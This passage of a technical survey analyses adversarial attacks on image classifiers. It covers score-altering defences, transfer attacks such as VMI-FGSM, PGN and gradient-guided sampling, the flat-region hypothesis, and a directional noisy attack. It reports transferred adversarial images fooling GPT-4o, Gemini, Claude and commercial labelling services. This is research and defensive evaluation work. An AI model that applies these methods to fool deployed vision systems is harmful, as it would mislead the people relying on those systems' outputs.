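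On ImageNet, the returned probabilities differed from the true ones by an average of 0.58 in $\ell_1$ distance, and by as much as 1.25, although the limit $\xi$ was 0.5. The rescaling and the repair of the top class, which come after the search, probably account for the excess. An average of 0.58 means that 29 percentage points of probability end up in the wrong classes, which matters to anyone who relies on the confidence scores. The average distance was 0.33 for random scaling, 0.28 for AAA-sine and 0.11 for random noise.

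GCD makes predictions take about 15% longer because it needs the model's derivatives. The slowdown from AAA is similar on CIFAR-10, where Chen and colleagues measured 1.16 milliseconds per image with the defence and 1.02 without it. Random scaling needs only one multiplication per class.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

GCD, AAA and random scaling all keep the predicted class, so they offer no protection against label-only attacks. Chen and colleagues accept this because such attacks need many more queries. In their test on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, a label-only attack left accuracy at 94.1% after 2,500 queries, while Square Attack reduced it to 0.3%. But label-only attacks have since improved. With two surrogate models, PARS-OPT brought the average perturbation on Inception v4 below the success threshold within 2,000 queries.

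A label-only attack is a good check on any defence that alters scores. It uses less information than a score-based attack, so if it does better with the same number of queries, the scores are misleading the attacker and the model itself is no more robust.

Random input noise still slows label-only attacks because it makes some labels unreliable, but PopSkipJump overcomes this with more queries.

A transfer attack finds its perturbation on a surrogate model and may never query the target before submitting the finished image. If it doesn't, altering the target's scores makes no difference, and adding noise to the target's inputs doesn't affect the attacker's computation. Qin and colleagues don't study these attacks. Adversarial training and certified smoothing remain useful against both transfer and query-based attacks because they change which images the model gets wrong.

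A defender can combine adversarial training with altered scores. By adding AAA to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues raised its accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack from 67.4% to 80.1%. An attacker who ignored the scores would still have had to fool the adversarially trained network. However, that network was less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one, at 87.0% compared with 94.8%.

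## Averaging nearby gradients so that an attack works on other models

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes exact gradients on a surrogate model, so sampling isn't needed to estimate a hidden gradient or average out randomness. But following the exact gradient tends to produce images that fool the surrogate and few other models. Averaging gradients sampled at nearby points helps the images fool more of them.

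Wang, Ge and colleagues measured the problem in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark from February 2026. They made adversarial images on a ResNet-50 with $\epsilon=16/255$, then tested them on that network and 12 other models. A single step of FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of images against the ResNet-50 and on an average of 28.7% against the others. Ten steps, each a tenth as large, succeeded on 99.6% against the ResNet-50 but only 21.7% on average against the others. The ten-step attack did worse than the single step on all 12 other models.

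Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, explain surrogate overfitting by comparing an attack to training a model. The image corresponds to the parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and the other models to the test data. With only one model to train on, a strong optimizer finds weaknesses specific to that model.

Part of the gap may come from the size of the perturbation. With ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, a pixel value changes by the full $\epsilon$ only if its gradient has the same sign at every step, whereas FGSM changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$. Anything that keeps the signs steady, including momentum, therefore also makes the perturbation larger.

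Averaging gradients over nearby points mostly cancels the parts that change over short distances and keeps the parts that persist across the neighbourhood. This should reduce overfitting to the surrogate if its peculiarities vary over short distances. The attacks below differ in where they measure the gradients. They all take ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ with $\epsilon=16/255$ and use the momentum of MI-FGSM with $\mu=1$.

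### VMI-FGSM, PGN and conditional sampling

VMI-FGSM, the attack of Wang and He, corrects the exact gradient with an average from the previous step. Let $G(x)$ be the mean of 20 gradients at points around $x$, where each pixel value differs from that of $x$ by a random amount of up to $1.5\epsilon$. In the momentum update, the attack replaces $\nabla f(x_t)$ with

$$\nabla f(x_t)+\big[G(x_{t-1})-\nabla f(x_{t-1})\big].$$

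Wang and He call the bracket the gradient variance, although it is a difference between two vectors. It is zero at the first step. The 2026 benchmark writes it at the current point $x_t$, in which case the exact gradients would cancel and leave only $G(x_t)$. In the original algorithm they cancel one step late. Ignoring the rescaling of each term, the momentum adds up to

$$\nabla f(x_t)+\sum_{s<t}G(x_s),$$

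which is the sum of all earlier averages plus one exact gradient at the current point. That one gradient can still have a lot of influence, because averaging 20 vectors that partly disagree gives a much shorter vector.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the correction raised the attack's success rate on Inception v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%, and on an adversarially trained network from 13.1% to 32.8%. The success rate on the surrogate stayed at 100%. A radius as small as $\epsilon/5$ helped noticeably. Success on ordinary networks peaked at a radius of $1.5\epsilon$, while success on adversarially trained networks was still rising at that radius.

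PGN, short for penalizing gradient norm, also tries to end up where the loss is not steep. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, maximize the loss minus a penalty on the length of its gradient. The exact gradient of that penalty requires second derivatives, so PGN approximates it:

1. Pick a random point $x'$ within $3\epsilon$ of the current adversarial point, and compute the gradient $g'$ there.
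2. Take a small step of length $s$ downhill from $x'$, and compute the gradient $g^*$ at the new point.
3. Take the mean of $g'$ and $g^*$.
4. Repeat this for 20 random points and average the results.

If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $x'$, then

$$\frac{g'+g^*}{2}\approx g'-\frac s2\,\frac{Hg'}{\|g'\|},$$

and $Hg'/\|g'\|$ is the direction in which the gradient gets longer fastest. The mean of the two gradients therefore points uphill and slightly away from steep places. (The published algorithm divides the downhill step by the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm. On a 299×299 image that would change a typical pixel value by about 0.00000002, so an implementation has to take a longer step for the second gradient to matter.)

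Ge and colleagues also used Inception v3 to generate the adversarial images. Against Inception v4, VMI-FGSM succeeded on 74.8% of images and PGN on 90.6%. PGN computes 40 gradients per step, compared with 21 for VMI-FGSM.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) draw only 20 random points within $2\epsilon$ and maximize the mean loss at these points minus $\lambda$ times its standard deviation. Ideally, they would move each point to the spot within $0.15\epsilon$ where this objective is lowest before measuring the gradient there. Searching for that spot would take extra gradients, so they use gradients from earlier steps to choose the direction. They renamed the attack maximin expected flatness (MEF) in a later version of the paper.

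The standard deviation term in the published method has almost no effect, which doesn't fit the method's motivation. It gives each sample's gradient a weight of $1-\lambda z$ instead of 1, where $z$ is how many standard deviations the sample's loss lies above the mean. Qiu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the step size, about 0.0006. With 20 samples, $z$ cannot exceed 4.4, so the weights change by at most 0.3% and the attack is practically plain gradient averaging.

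The other detail is the direction of the shift. The simple rule moves each point against its gradient from the previous step. The version in the main experiments, which transferred better, is

$$x'_{t,i}=x_{t,i}-0.15\,\epsilon\;\mathrm{sign}(g_{t-2,i}-g_{t-1,i}).$$

At the second step of the attack, the older gradient is still zero, so the formula moves every point uphill. At later steps it moves them along the most recent change in the gradient, so the better version does not simply search for the worst nearby point.

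The attack's success rate depended on the size of the shift, rising as the shift grew to $0.15\epsilon$ and falling sharply from $0.2\epsilon$ on. When transferred from a ResNet-50 to Inception-ResNet v2, the attack had a success rate of 86.4%, compared with 78.5% for PGN, and used half as many gradients.

### Following the last sample's gradient

Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, move the samples uphill on purpose, and much farther. Their attack, which they presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, places the $i$-th sample at

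$$\hat x_i=x_t+|p_i|\;\mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1}),$$

where $g_{i-1}$ is the gradient at the previous sample and $|p_i|$ is a separate random distance for each pixel value, uniform between 0 and $2\epsilon$. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. One step of the attack works as follows.

1. Start with random signs, since there is no previous sample yet.
2. Draw the random distances, move each pixel value of the current adversarial point up or down according to the signs, and compute the exact gradient there.
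3. Take the signs of this gradient and repeat, until there are 20 samples.
4. Add up the 20 gradients, divide by the $\ell_1$ norm of the sum, and add the result to the momentum.
5. Move every pixel value by $\epsilon/10$ according to the sign of the momentum, and project back into the budget.

The samples are as far from the current point as with random sampling at the same radius, because only the signs differ. Each pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ on average, which is as far as the whole ten-step attack can move it. For a given set of signs, the sample's displacement has a cosine of 0.87 with the sign direction, so in P-RGF's terms about 75% of its squared length lies along that direction. Such a strong bias toward one direction would distort an estimate made from value-based probes. Here the attack computes a full gradient at each sample, so the bias only affects where it measures the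 gradient. Many samples lie outside the perturbation budget, but this does no harm because the attacker never submits them.

Using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Niu and colleagues compared this rule with random sampling and with momentum guidance, which takes the signs from the sum of all the gradients measured so far in the step. The first row comes from their main comparison and the others from their ablation.

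| Where the attack measures gradients | Success on the surrogate | Average on 8 other models |
|---|---|---|
| At the current point only (MI-FGSM) | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| At random nearby points | 97.3% | 63.7% |
| Along the signs of the accumulated gradient | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| Along the signs of the last gradient | 99.3% | 79.9% |

Random sampling more than doubles the attack's success rate on the other models, and following the last gradient adds another 16 points. Following the accumulated gradient is worse than sampling without guidance. Both guided versions look ahead in the uphill direction, so that alone can't explain the gain from following the last gradient.

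Niu and colleagues explain the results in terms of exploitation, which means reaching a high loss on the surrogate, and exploration, which means finding a broad region of high loss that other models are likely to share. MI-FGSM climbs quickly to a high, narrow peak. Random sampling finds broader regions, but its samples point in inconsistent directions, so their average climbs less efficiently. With accumulated momentum, a few unreliable early gradients determine the signs for the rest of the step, so the later samples all lie on much the same side. A rule that uses only the last gradient can change direction from one sample to the next.

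Their measurements agree with this account. The later gradients were very similar to the step's final average under momentum guidance, and less similar under gradient guidance. The loss surface around the finished images was about as flat as with random sampling, but the loss was higher.

The trade-off is easier to see in targeted attacks, because nearly every untargeted attack succeeds on the surrogate. With the ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM produced the chosen label for 98.1% of images on that model and almost none on the other eight. PGN's success rate was 49.5% on the surrogate and averaged 1.5% on the other models. Gradient-guided sampling reached 90.7% and 8.5%, so it recovered most of the surrogate success that PGN had lost, but targeted attacks still rarely transferred.

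In untargeted attacks, gradient-guided sampling also beat PGN by 6 to 8 points on average with Inception v3 or a vision transformer as the surrogate. With the ResNet-50, its perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ length of 18.2, compared with 18.4 for PGN, so larger perturbations don't explain its lead. Over ten runs and six models, gradient-guided sampling averaged 85.1% with the ResNet-50 as the surrogate, compared with 76.4% for conditional sampling, but with Inception v3 it was slightly behind, at 69.6% compared with 70.4%. PGN did better than gradient-guided sampling against a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, at 47.0% compared with 42.1%.

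### Tests on multimodal models

Niu and colleagues also tested models that take both images and text. They made the adversarial images using a combination of a ResNet-50, an Inception v3 and a vision transformer. They then gave each image-text model an adversarial image with its correct label and asked whether the two matched. The table gives the share of images that each model still matched to the correct label, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

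| Model version | No attack | MI-FGSM | PGN | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 77.1% | 77.0% | 56.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 84.0% | 77.3% | 49.0% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, version 002 | 85.6% | 81.8% | 69.6% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 002 | 80.9% | 76.5% | 64.1% | 55.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 68.3% | 61.0% | 45.1% | 40.0% |

Gradient-guided sampling lowered the average from 79.2% to 47.5%. The MI-FGSM images, which have the same budget, lowered it by only 4.5 points. They are a rough control for the effect of visible noise, so most of the drop under gradient-guided sampling comes from the pattern of the perturbation.

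A yes-or-no question about a single label is a narrow test of image understanding. A model that answers no to "hog" may still describe the picture correctly using different words. All five versions also date from 2024, so the numbers may not apply to newer models.

The results were similar on the image-labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. On average, the services labelled 60.3% of images correctly without an attack, 22.0% with PGN and 15.6% with gradient-guided sampling.

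### The February 2026 benchmark

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose their own baselines and settings. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues runs many attacks under the same conditions, with one surrogate, one perturbation budget and ten steps for each iterative attack. It isn't completely independent, because its first two authors also helped develop VMI-FGSM and PGN, but the gradient-based attack that performed best, MEF, came from another group. The comparison does not include gradient-guided sampling.

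| Attack | All 13 models | Without the surrogate | Vision transformer (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 27.7% | 21.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% | 14.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 48.8% | 31.9% |
| PGN | 70.6% | 68.2% | 50.1% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 90.4% | 90.6% |

The benchmark's averages, in the first column, include the surrogate. Leaving it out lowers every average but doesn't change the order. MEF beats MI-FGSM by 54 points on the vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from the surrogate's, and by an average of 43 points across all models other than the surrogate. On an adversarially trained model, the plain attack succeeds 39.7% of the time and MEF only 47.6%. Even the weakest attacks score about 40% on that model, so its ordinary errors probably account for much of these success rates.

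Several newer attacks performed worse than VMI-FGSM in this test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers, which often left out strong baselines.

Rankings also depend on the target. Against one of the 13 models, a classifier protected by randomized smoothing, MEF succeeded on 41.2% of images and RAP, an attack that raises the lowest loss in a neighbourhood, succeeded on 32.0%. Qiu and colleagues had also attacked a smoothed classifier, using images crafted on a ResNet-50, and found the opposite order, with 66.6% for RAP and 51.8% for their own attack.

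Sampling adds computation. MI-FGSM needs ten gradients per image, gradient-guided sampling 200 and PGN 400. When Niu and colleagues timed the attacks on a ResNet-50, MI-FGSM processed 43.5 images per second, gradient-guided sampling 4.9 and PGN 2.5. The slowdown hardly matters to an attacker, because gradient-guided sampling still takes only about a fifth of a second per image and none of the gradients requires a query to the target. It matters more for adversarial training, which attacks every training image repeatedly.

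More computation doesn't produce better transfer by itself either. RAP uses about 2,800 gradients per image in the settings of Niu and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, RAP's average success rate across nine models, including the surrogate, was 52.1%, compared with 82.1% for gradient-guided sampling.

A more serious objection comes from the last row of the table, where OPS beats MEF by almost 14 points. OPS changes the input with image transformations as well as random perturbations. Averaging over transformations is the same operation as EOT, except that the attacker chooses the transformations to avoid overfitting rather than to copy a defence's randomness. Transformations can also produce images that noise cannot. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes many pixel values by more than $2\epsilon$ but leaves its content intact, whereas noise that large would ruin it.

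Some transformations work less well. In the benchmark, random resizing and padding averaged 49.6%, and averaging over shifted copies only 38.8%. The approaches also work well together. When Niu and colleagues added gradient-guided sampling to random resizing and padding, the average rose from 51.3% to 90.1%.

### Do flat regions cause transfer?

Most of these attacks rely on the flat-region hypothesis. Ge and colleagues state it as the assumption that, of two adversarial versions of an image, the one whose neighbourhood has the smaller maximum gradient tends to transfer better. The idea comes from training, where solutions in flat parts of the loss surface often do better on new data.

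Their main evidence is that adding the gradient penalty raised average success on other models by 5.3 points for the plain iterative attack and 7.2 points for MI-FGSM. Both Ge and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory connecting flatness to transfer.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, tried to supply one. Let $D(x)$ be the target's loss minus the surrogate's loss, and let $F$ be the surrogate's predicted probability. For small perturbations and under several other assumptions, they show that

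$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\,D(x+\delta)^2\le{}&\mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2+C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]\\&+(1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla\log F(x+\delta)\|^2\big]\\&+2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2\sum_i\big|\partial_i^2\log F(x+\delta)\big|\Big],\end{aligned}$$

where $C$ is at most 1. The first line measures how much the two models already differ on clean inputs. The other two contain the slope and curvature of the surrogate at the adversarial point, so a flat region makes them smaller. But flatness does nothing about the first line, and Fan and colleagues conclude that it contributes to transfer without guaranteeing it.

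The conclusion is sensible, but the bound supports it only weakly, because an upper limit on the loss difference can be far above the actual difference. The result also holds only for small perturbations. But Niu and colleagues used perturbations with a length of about 18, which multiplies the slope and curvature terms by more than 300.

Results from the attacks also count against a simple version of the flatness hypothesis. Niu and colleagues observed that PGN makes the surface flatter than random sampling does but lowers its peak, and they credit their own gain to both height and flatness. In the attack of Qiu and colleagues, the term meant to reward flatness is almost too small to have any effect, yet the attack transfers better than PGN in the benchmark.

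Flatness may be mostly a by-product. An attack that follows the average gradient of a neighbourhood raises the average loss there, so it ends up where the loss is high at many nearby points, whether or not flatness helps transfer. Transfer could improve simply because averaging removes the parts of the gradient that are specific to the surrogate. Separating the two explanations would require comparing images with the same surrogate loss and perturbation size but different flatness.

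More recent papers mostly keep the hypothesis and change the definition of flatness. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) argues that RAP and PGN consider only the gradient, and adds curvature. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) proposes a new measure because existing ones can be misleading. Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, also measure the surface along the path to the optimum. All three papers report better attacks, but we can't tell from a higher success rate alone which property of the surface caused it.

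### Small and large sampling radii

As the sampling radius shrinks to zero, all 20 samples of gradient-guided sampling move to the current adversarial point and have the same gradient, so their sum is 20 times that gradient. Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm removes the factor of 20, and the attack becomes MI-FGSM. The same happens with random or momentum-guided samples, so the differences between the sampling methods in the ablation disappear.

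VMI-FGSM also becomes MI-FGSM, as Wang and He point out, because its correction vanishes. PGN does not quite become MI-FGSM, because it still computes a second gradient slightly downhill and so still penalizes steep regions.

Very large radii also reduce success. For gradient-guided sampling from a ResNet-50, success on ordinary networks peaked at $2\epsilon$. Success on adversarially trained networks kept rising past $2\epsilon$, but above $3.5\epsilon$ success declined on all eight other models. The radius controls only how far away the samples lie. At any radius, about 75% of their squared displacement is along the signs of the last gradient, and the attack has no setting to change that share.

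## Setting the concentration of samples around the current attack direction

Gradient-guided sampling biases samples toward the last gradient by a fixed amount. In the directional noisy attack (DN) from *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026), an adjustable concentration $\kappa$ sets how strongly samples are biased toward the current attack direction, from not at all to completely.

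Rossolini aims to find out what attacks show about a model's general robustness. An attack searches for the worst perturbation of a given size, and random noise of the same size may never come near it. An attack's success rate may therefore be a poor measure of robustness to random disturbances, though researchers sometimes use it that way. DN searches for perturbations that still cause errors when mixed with a lot of noise.

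### Directional perturbation risk

Take the finished perturbation $\delta$ from any attack, and let $v=\delta/\|\delta\|_2$ be its direction. Add standard Gaussian noise $z$ to $\kappa$ times this direction, and rescale the result to the size of $\delta$ in whichever norm the budget uses:

$$\xi=\kappa v+z,\qquad \eta=\|\delta\|\,\frac{\xi}{\|\xi\|}.$$

The vector $\xi$ has the distribution $N(\kappa v, I)$. The directional perturbation risk is the probability that the model misclassifies the clean input when this mixture is added to it,

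$$R(\kappa)=\mathbb{P}\,(h(x+\eta)\ne y),$$

where $h$ gives the model's predicted class and $y$ is the correct one.

At $\kappa=0$ the samples do not depend on the attack direction, so the risk is the model's error rate under random noise and is the same for every attack. As $\kappa$ grows without bound, $\eta$ approaches $\delta$, so the risk approaches 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and its average over many images approaches the attack success rate.

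Rossolini estimates the risk from 256 samples per image and reports two numbers for each attack. The first is the average risk at $\kappa=d^{1/4}$ (a $\kappa$ of about 20 for a 224×224 photograph and 7 for a CIFAR-10 image). The second is the smallest $\kappa$ at which the average risk reaches 25%. A lower value means that the attack direction tolerates more noise.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Webb and colleagues (2018) with the general definition of robustness as a probability of failure. Failure means that a perturbation drawn from a chosen distribution gives some wrong class a score at least as high as that of the correct class. In Rossolini's version, the distribution depends on the attack.

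### The attack

DN uses the same samples to search for a perturbation.

1. Compute the exact gradient at the clean input and take a first step. There is no perturbation yet, and so no direction to lean toward.
2. At each later step, let $v$ be the direction of the current perturbation $\delta$, and draw $N$ vectors from $N(\kappa_{\text{adv}}v, I)$.
3. Rescale each vector to the current size of $\delta$ and add it to the clean input.
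4. Compute the exact loss gradient at each of these $N$ points and average them.
5. Add the average to the momentum, take a step, and project back into the budget.

The concentration used during the attack, $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$, is separate from the one used to measure the risk afterwards. On ImageNet, Rossolini sets $\kappa_{\text{adv}}=100$ and takes ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$, with ten samples per step. This takes about 90 gradients per image, less than half as many as PGN needs with the same number of samples.

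The transfer attacks in the previous section centre their samples on the current adversarial point. DN centres them on the clean input and uses the current adversarial point only to set their preferred direction and distance. It has no separate smoothing width because the noise grows with the perturbation.

### Angles in 150,528 dimensions

The cosine similarity between a sample and $v$ is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\xi\cdot v}{\|\xi\|_2}=\frac{\kappa+z\cdot v}{\|\kappa v+z\|_2}.$$

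In the numerator, $z\cdot v$ is a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance one. The squared length in the denominator averages $\kappa^2+d$, because $v$ contributes $\kappa^2$, each of the $d$ noise entries contributes 1, and the cross term averages zero. In high dimensions the length hardly varies, so

$$\mathbb{E}\cos\theta\approx\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{d+\kappa^2}}.$$

*Projected Normal Distribution* (Herrera-Esposito and Burge, 2025) derives the exact mean of a rescaled Gaussian of this kind. For a 224×224 colour image, the exact mean agrees with the approximation to within one part in 100,000.

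The next table applies the formula with $d=150{,}528$ and an $\ell_2$ budget. The last column takes the length of the current perturbation as 1, so every sample is at distance 1 from the clean input.

| κ | Mean cosine with v | Angle from v | Distance from the current adversarial point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 87° | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 75.5° | 1.23 |
| 224 | 0.50 | 60° | 1.00 |
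| 388 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 21° | 0.37 |

The clean input, the sample and the adversarial point form a triangle. The two sides that meet at the clean input have length 1, so the distance from the sample to the adversarial point is $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$. This distance exceeds 1 whenever $\cos\theta < 1/2$, which holds for every $\kappa$ below $\sqrt{d/3}=224$. At DN's setting of $\kappa=100$, the samples are therefore farther from the current adversarial point than from the clean input.

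In this many dimensions, the samples form a thin ring around $v$, not the cluster centred on $v$ that the word "concentration" suggests. Noise changes the component along $v$ by about 1, while the whole vector is about 388 long, so at $\kappa=20$ the angle from $v$ has a standard deviation of only 0.15°. Nearly all samples lie between 86.6° and 87.5° from $v$.

The squared cosine corresponds to $\lambda$ in P-RGF. It is 6% at $\kappa=100$ and would reach the 75% of gradient-guided sampling at a $\kappa$ of about 670.

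Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the angles stay the same, but the samples are much shorter. Rescaling now divides by the largest entry of $\xi$, so that the largest change equals the budget. Among 150,528 Gaussian numbers the largest is about 4.6 times the typical size, so a typical pixel value changes by less than a quarter of the budget. The attack's own perturbation changes most pixel values by nearly the full budget. A sample therefore contains only about 5% of the attack's perturbation at $\kappa=100$, compared with 25% under $\ell_2$, and about 1% at $\kappa=20$.

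### The von Mises–Fisher distribution

Statisticians usually describe directions that cluster around a mean direction $v$ with the von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density at a unit vector $u$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa_F\,v\cdot u}$. It also has a concentration parameter, written here as $\kappa_F$, and is uniform when $\kappa_F=0$.

Both distributions come from the same Gaussian. At a point $Ru$, at distance $R$ from the origin, the density of $N(\kappa v,I)$ is proportional to

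$$e^{-\|Ru-\kappa v\|^2/2}\;\propto\;e^{\kappa R\,v\cdot u},$$

because $R$ and $\kappa$ are constant. Keeping only the draws of length exactly $R$ therefore gives a von Mises–Fisher distribution with $\kappa_F=\kappa R$. DN keeps all the draws and rescales them, which gives what statisticians call a projected normal distribution.

Mardia and Miranda de Sá (2026), in *The projected isotropic normal distribution with applications in neuroscience*, compare the two on a circle, where they model the phase of brain signals. The distributions agree when the concentration is very low or very high, and differ most at about $\kappa_F=2.7$. For images the difference is negligible. With no lean, the length of a draw is 388 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so selecting draws by length changes almost nothing. DN's directions therefore nearly follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution with

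$$\kappa_F\approx\kappa\sqrt{d+\kappa^2}.$$

*Mixture of von Mises-Fisher distribution with sparse prototypes* (2022) gives a standard estimate of $\kappa_F$ from the mean cosine $\bar r$, $(\bar r d-\bar r^3)/(1-\bar r^2)$, which leads to the same values.

The concentrations $\kappa$ and $\kappa_F$ are easy to confuse. A $\kappa$ of 20 in DN corresponds to a $\kappa_F$ of about 7,800, and a $\kappa$ of 100 to about 40,000. A von Mises–Fisher distribution with $\kappa_F=20$ would be practically uniform in this many dimensions, with a mean cosine of 0.0001.

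DN's version is also easier to work with. The exact mean cosine of a von Mises–Fisher distribution is a ratio of Bessel functions. *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* (2016) warns that computing these functions can overflow or underflow, and recommends an approximation that doesn't use them. Sampling from DN's distribution takes only Gaussian noise, an addition and a division.

### No concentration and complete concentration

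At $\kappa_{\text{adv}}=0$ the samples surround the clean input evenly. They depend on the size of the current perturbation but not its direction, so changing that direction does not affect the average loss over the samples. The attack still moves because it follows the average gradient at these points. If that gradient changes little as the samples spread outward, all ten steps have nearly the same signs, and the result is close to the single step of FGSM. Rossolini reports that most of the attack's effect in this case comes from the first step, which uses no noise.

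As $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$ grows without bound, all the samples converge to the current adversarial point, so their average gradient converges to the gradient there. Because DN keeps momentum, the attack then becomes MI-FGSM. It becomes PGD only if momentum is also removed.

Rossolini's results on CIFAR-10 show how quickly DN approaches this limit. For CIFAR-10 images, $\sqrt d$ is only 55, so a $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$ of 100 puts the samples 29° from $v$. With a VGG-16 network and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, this version of DN succeeded on 89.9% of images and MI-FGSM on 90.9%, both with a risk of 0.057. Under $\ell_2$ the two attacks gave quite different results, perhaps because they take their $\ell_2$ steps differently.

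### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The main test used 2,000 random ImageNet validation images and four networks: ResNet-50, WideResNet-101, VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B. The budgets were 4/255 and 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$, and 0.5 and 1.0 under $\ell_2$. PGD ran for 5 or 20 steps without momentum.

On the ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255, DN had an average risk of 0.178 at $\kappa=d^{1/4}$, while 20-step PGD had 0.031. Their success rates were almost the same, at 99.5% and 100%. With 2,000 images, the standard error of these risks is below 0.01, so the difference is far larger than chance would produce.

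On ViT-B, DN's success rate fell to 87.8%, and FGSM matched or slightly exceeded DN's risk in some settings. These results contradict Rossolini's claim that DN has the highest risk at $d^{1/4}$ in all configurations. FGSM often came second on the other networks too, although researchers usually regard it as a weak attack.

PGN did better than PGD but had a low risk compared with DN. Rossolini therefore doubts that robustness to broad noise has much to do with the flat loss surface that PGN looks for to improve transfer.

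The CIFAR-10 test compared several values of $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$. These are the results for a ResNet-32, with the risk measured at $\kappa=d^{1/4}$.

| Attack | Risk, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Success | Risk, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN, κ_adv = 10 | 0.13 | 93.0% | 0.25 | 87.4% |
| DN, κ_adv = 100 | 0.097 | 99.9% | 0.11 | 99.7% |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 73.7% | 0.16 | 56.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.103 | 99.7% | 0.20 | 94.3% |
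| PGD, 20 steps | 0.032 | 100% | 0.063 | 99.9% |
| PGN | 0.079 | 99.9% | 0.086 | 99.6% |

With $\kappa_{\text{adv}}=10$, DN had the highest risk on both CIFAR-10 networks at every budget. With $\kappa_{\text{adv}}=100$, MI-FGSM matched or exceeded DN's risk at all four budgets on the ResNet-32.

Much of DN's advantage over PGD does not come from the noise. MI-FGSM adds no noise, and differs from the PGD baseline in its momentum, step size and number of steps. In the four $\ell_\infty$ comparisons on CIFAR-10, it closed 67% to 83% of the gap in risk between 20-step PGD and DN with $\kappa_{\text{adv}}=10$, and sampling accounts for the remainder. The effect of momentum seems to be smaller on ImageNet, where Rossolini describes similar but more limited gains for MI-FGSM.

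Rossolini also varied $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$ from 0 to 200 on ImageNet. At high $\kappa$, the risk was lowest with $\kappa_{\text{adv}}=0$ and increased with larger values. At low $\kappa$, raising $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$ slightly lowered the risk, though the curves for values below 100 lay close together. Values of 50 and 100 were good compromises, and the general advice is to stay well below $\sqrt d$. Using more than ten samples or ten steps made little difference.

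### What the risk responds to

A flat decision boundary helps to explain these rankings. Let $\Delta$ be the distance from the clean input to the boundary, $\rho$ the cosine between $v$ and the shortest way there, and $r$ the $\ell_2$ length of the samples. A sample moves the input toward the boundary by $r(\kappa\rho+n)/\sqrt{d+\kappa^2}$, where $n$ is a standard Gaussian number. The model errs when this exceeds $\Delta$, so

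$$R(\kappa)=\Phi\!\left(\kappa\rho-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{d+\kappa^2}}{r}\right).$$

Suppose a 224×224 image lies 0.02 from the boundary and the samples have length 1. Samples of pure noise cross the boundary about four times in $10^{15}$. At $\kappa=20$, small differences in the attack direction's alignment $\rho$ greatly change how often samples cross. They cross 59% of the time when $\rho=0.4$, but only about once in 12,000 when $\rho=0.2$.

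At low $\kappa$ the samples contain only a small part of the attack's perturbation, so the relevant boundary is the one near the clean input. FGSM follows the gradient at the clean input, so its direction should suit this boundary well. PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves away, and its final direction may suit the far end of its path better than the start. Momentum keeps the early gradients in the sum. PGN searches for flat regions around the current adversarial point, which is far from most of these samples, so its low risk is only weak evidence about whether flatness helps against noise.

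The formula also predicts that, for low $\kappa$, the risk depends mainly on how far the samples move along $v$, which is $r\kappa/\sqrt{d+\kappa^2}$. Doubling the budget should then halve the $\kappa$ needed for a given risk. In Rossolini's data for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, DN with $\kappa_{\text{adv}}=10$ reached a risk of 25% at $\kappa=12$ with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and at $\kappa=6$ with a budget of 1.0. The movement along $v$ was 0.106 and 0.108 respectively. On the ResNet-32, the two values were further apart, at 0.063 and 0.072.

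Risk at low $\kappa$ is therefore close to the success rate of the same perturbation shrunk to a small fraction of its size. This is useful to know about an attack, but it has more to do with small directed changes than with noise.

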